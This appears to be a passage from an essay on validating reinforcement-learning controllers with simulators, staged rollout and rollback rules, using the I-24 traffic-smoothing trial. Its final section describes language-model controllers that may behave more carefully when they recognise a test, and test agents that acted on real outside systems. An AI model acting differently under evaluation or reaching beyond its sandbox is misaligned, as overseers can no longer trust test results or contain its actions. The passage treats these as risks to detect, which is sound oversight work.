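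In the one-lane training simulator, the lead car replayed speeds recorded on a real trip. The automated car followed it, with a line of simulated drivers behind. The recordings covered 60 trips and 772 kilometres. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* mentions such mixtures of simulation and recorded data as a variant of training in a faithful replica. Using recorded data makes the traffic waves realistic with little effort, but the lead car cannot react to the controller, and no one can cut in because there is only one lane.

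Before the trial, the team simulated 24 combinations of planner and car controller in three situations and compared each with traffic made up entirely of human drivers. They measured fuel economy, the number of cars getting through, and average speed. The network's reward did not include the last two. In stop-and-go traffic, the team wanted better fuel economy without making the other measures worse. At a bottleneck, they wanted more cars to get through, and on a free-flowing road they wanted no measure to get worse. They chose the combination that best met these conditions, which required the simulator to rank the candidates but not to forecast actual fuel use.

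The most obvious difference from the simulation was that drivers often left the controller off. It was active 38 per cent of the time on 16 November and 78 per cent on 17 November. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to drivers' growing comfort with the automation and to more reliable traffic information. On the first day, the road had the equivalent of 38 controlled cars on average, so a simulation with 100 would not have matched the test. The simulator did not account for this difference between intended and actual use, which is similar to the difference between a fishing quota and the real catch.

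The evidence on fuel is harder to judge. The team's earlier simulations of congested traffic had shown savings of roughly 10 per cent. Lee and colleagues give no overall figure for the road, but they point to places where the cars seemed to help. On 16 November, one wave shrank as it passed two active cars, grew as four inactive ones drove through it, and shrank again when it reached several active ones. They also found high fuel use between kilometres 5.0 and 6.5, where all the controllers were off. However, the road climbs between kilometres 5 and 6, which raises fuel use by itself. The next day had no similar patch of high fuel use on the same hill, but two days are too few to rule out other differences in traffic.

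*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports a more precise result from the same experiment, for a single Toyota controlled by a hand-written formula instead of a neural network. Speed variance in the traffic up to 600 metres behind the car fell by around 50 per cent. Smoother speeds should save fuel, but this figure doesn't measure fuel use. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a third party's summary of an account by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. That figure is second-hand and covers only nearby traffic, so it can't settle whether the simulations were right about the whole road.

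The trial also raised a question about how the objective affects other drivers. INFORMS (2023), the professional association for operations research, notes that slow, steady driving may open large gaps, which could anger other drivers or let them cut in. The designers anticipated this by penalising long gaps and limiting how far below the current speed a controller could go. The reported results cover speed and fuel but not how other drivers reacted to the gaps. However, 276 cameras recorded every vehicle on about four miles of the road, so researchers could count the cut-ins. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), which covers a later system of learned speed limits on the same motorway, describes a plan to use these recordings to judge the warnings from the drivers' point of view.

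While planning the trial, the team considered sending all 100 cars round one loop, but realised that they would probably clog an exit and create a queue reaching back onto the motorway. A model of a single lane with no exits could not have predicted this queue. The team split the cars between two routes instead. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes an agent-based simulation for evaluating the traffic as part of this preparation.

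### Handing over control in stages

Since a clean result leaves real doubt, operators have good reason to hand over control gradually. Each stage can reveal different faults.

| Stage | What the controller does | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Receives live data and records what it would do | Bad data, delays, strange decisions | The effects of those decisions |
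| Limited authority | Acts within tight limits or in a few places | Effects on real people, on a small scale | Harms that need more freedom or more copies |
| Full control under watch | Acts freely while staff compare results with predictions | Slow adaptation and effects of scale | Harms that nobody measures |

In shadow running, the old controller still runs the system while the new one only makes recommendations. Engineers could see the merging controller recommend on the first morning that cars stop on an open slip road, but they could not see the resulting queue, because no car would stop. The problem grows with time. If an epidemic controller recommends a lockdown on day 10 and the government does not impose one, the controller's recommendation on day 20 is based on data from an epidemic that the lockdown would have changed.

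Shadow running also lets engineers test the twin, as the snapshots did at the Swedish forge. They can give the twin the old controller's actions each morning and compare its predictions with what happens by noon, but this tests the twin only under the way the system is run now.

Limits on a controller's authority can be specific. On Interstate 24, the network could set a car's cruise control only from 15 miles per hour below the car's recent average speed to 5 above it, and always between 20 and 73. The car's own cruise control still managed the distance to the car ahead. If someone turned on the new controller while off the motorway, the car used its normal cruise control instead.

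A limit like this can hide a flawed objective, as can the penalties for unfamiliar conditions used in training. A merging controller that cannot choose a speed below 20 miles per hour cannot park its cars on the slip road, so average speed looks like a good reward. If the city removes the limit because the trial went well, it removes the only thing that prevented this failure. Operators should treat every increase in the controller's authority as a new test, beginning with new simulated runs under the wider limits.

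Small trials can also miss harms that come from scale. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Los Gatos, a California town where routing apps contributed to congestion on suburban roads. The apps suggested a short cut that stopped working well when many people took it. A trial with 20 drivers would have shown shorter journeys for all of them. Finding the quickest route for each user was the wrong objective for a town whose residents also wanted quiet streets, so the simulator may not have been at fault.

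### When to switch back

Before the controller goes live, operators should write down the conditions for switching back to the previous system, because afterwards they will have reasons to explain away bad results. The twin can supply the thresholds. For example, if the average wait on a slip road is between one and three minutes in 95 per cent of simulated mornings, a real average outside that range is a warning. The exceptional circumstances provisions for fisheries use the same kind of check.

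One such warning should rarely end a trial. With ten independent measures, each with its own 95 per cent range, at least one will fall outside its range on 40 per cent of mornings even if the twin is perfect. A better rule might be to switch back when the same measure is outside its range on three mornings in a row. If the mornings are independent, chance alone would cause this for any one measure in about 1 in 8,000 sets of three mornings. Serious harms, such as collisions, need a different rule because three mornings is too long to wait.

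The ranges do not show where the fault lies, so engineers still have to compare the written score with the other measures. They also need to watch for bad results that the twin correctly predicted. If the twin predicted five-minute waits and the city approved them without asking the bus company, the live data will match the forecast even though passengers are missing their connections.

Switching back to the old controller works only if staff have kept it running, remember how to use it, and know what to do with 200 cars already waiting when the change comes. Some harm also remains after the new controller is switched off. In the invented fishery with a growth rate of 0.3, a fixed quota of 100 tonnes reduces the stock from 500 tonnes to 424 in three years. If surveys can be 20 per cent too high or too low, managers may see no decline in a three-year trial, although the stock will run out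 in year 13. A trial of a slow system needs to track early signs of trouble, such as the number of young fish, and it may still be too short.

### Was it the controller?

Traffic can improve because of the new controller, the weather or a school holiday. To separate these causes, a city can choose between the old and new controllers at random each day and compare the results. This takes longer than people usually expect. Suppose average journey time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of three minutes, and the new controller makes journeys one minute longer. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the city needs about 280 weekdays, which is more than a year.

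A twin can shorten the trial. For each day, engineers use it to estimate what journey times would have been under the old controller, given that day's weather and demand. They then compare the differences between real and estimated times under the two controllers. If the twin explains three quarters of the day-to-day variance, the remaining standard deviation is 1.5 minutes and the city needs only about 70 weekdays. Even if every estimate is five minutes too low, the comparison is unaffected because the error is the same for both controllers.

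Switching controllers every day gives drivers no time to adapt, which is a serious drawback when testing objectives. In the ring-road example, the harm appears only after hundreds of drivers have changed their route, and they would not change it for a controller that runs every other day. Blocks of several weeks give people time to respond, but leave fewer blocks to compare. If adaptation is the main worry, a city may have to use the longer blocks and accept a less precise estimate.

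The live stages also can't rule out rare failures. By the rule of three, 30 clean mornings are compatible with a failure on one morning in ten. But live stages can reveal common effects that the simulator leaves out, which no number of simulated runs could. Suppose a live trial catches half of the 130 flawed objectives that passed the simulated test earlier, and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 720 sound ones. The share of flawed objectives then falls from 15 to about 9 per cent, while a second clean test in the simulator lowered it only to 14.

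### Keeping a record of the objective

Objectives tend to change once a system is running. A city might add a penalty for long waits in April and raise it in June after complaints, and by the following year nobody may remember which objective passed the simulated test. Gilbert and colleagues propose tracking such changes in a document called a Reward Report. It records what the system optimises, why the designers chose that objective, what they expect to happen, and what evidence would prove them wrong. The designers update it throughout the system's life.

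Existing documents, such as the model cards that developers publish with AI models, mainly describe a finished product. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a new card for every version would not be enough, because the cards don't explain the choices behind a design or the assumptions that later events could overturn. They also want the reports to cover what happens after release, when a system's decisions begin to shape the data it learns from. Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. An appendix gives another example, for traffic control, built around Flow, software from Berkeley that connects traffic simulators to reinforcement learning.

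For the merging controller, an entry might record that the city rewards average speed because road sensors measure it directly, and that it rejected journey time because most drivers don't share their location. The entry would include the assumption that faster traffic means shorter journeys. It would also include the evidence that would count against this assumption, such as an average wait of more than three minutes on any slip road, and the person who checks for it each month. To write the entry, someone would have to think about slip roads before the first simulated run.

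The record should also give the simulator version and the limits on the controller's authority at each approval. If the city changes the reward in June, staff can see that the clean runs from March tested a different objective. Keeping this record won't reveal problems by itself, and designers who never thought of waiting times will leave them out of it too. It helps most if bus operators or residents can read it and object.

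### Controllers that can recognise a test

All of this assumes that a controller behaves the same way in the simulator and in the real system when it receives the same data. That is reasonable for a network that receives only speeds and distances. A controller built on a language model may also process street names, dates, error messages and its own instructions, any of which could indicate that the traffic is simulated. If it has learned to be more careful during evaluation, its clean runs in the simulator are evidence only of how it behaves when evaluated.

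Evaluators can check for this by giving the model identical traffic records, labelled once as live and once as simulated, and comparing its decisions. Kadian and colleagues ran the same code on simulated and real robots, changing only one line, and doing the same here would remove many accidental clues. If the decisions differ, the city cannot rely on the simulated results. If they agree, some doubt remains, because the model may have recognised both as tests. Shadow running on real data is harder to mistake for a simulation, though the model could still notice that its recommendations never take effect.

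A language-model controller with access to tools may also act outside the simulator. In several cases in 2026, agents that AI companies were testing acted on real outside systems. A city should therefore run such a controller on a network with no connection to its traffic lights until the city has approved the first live stage.
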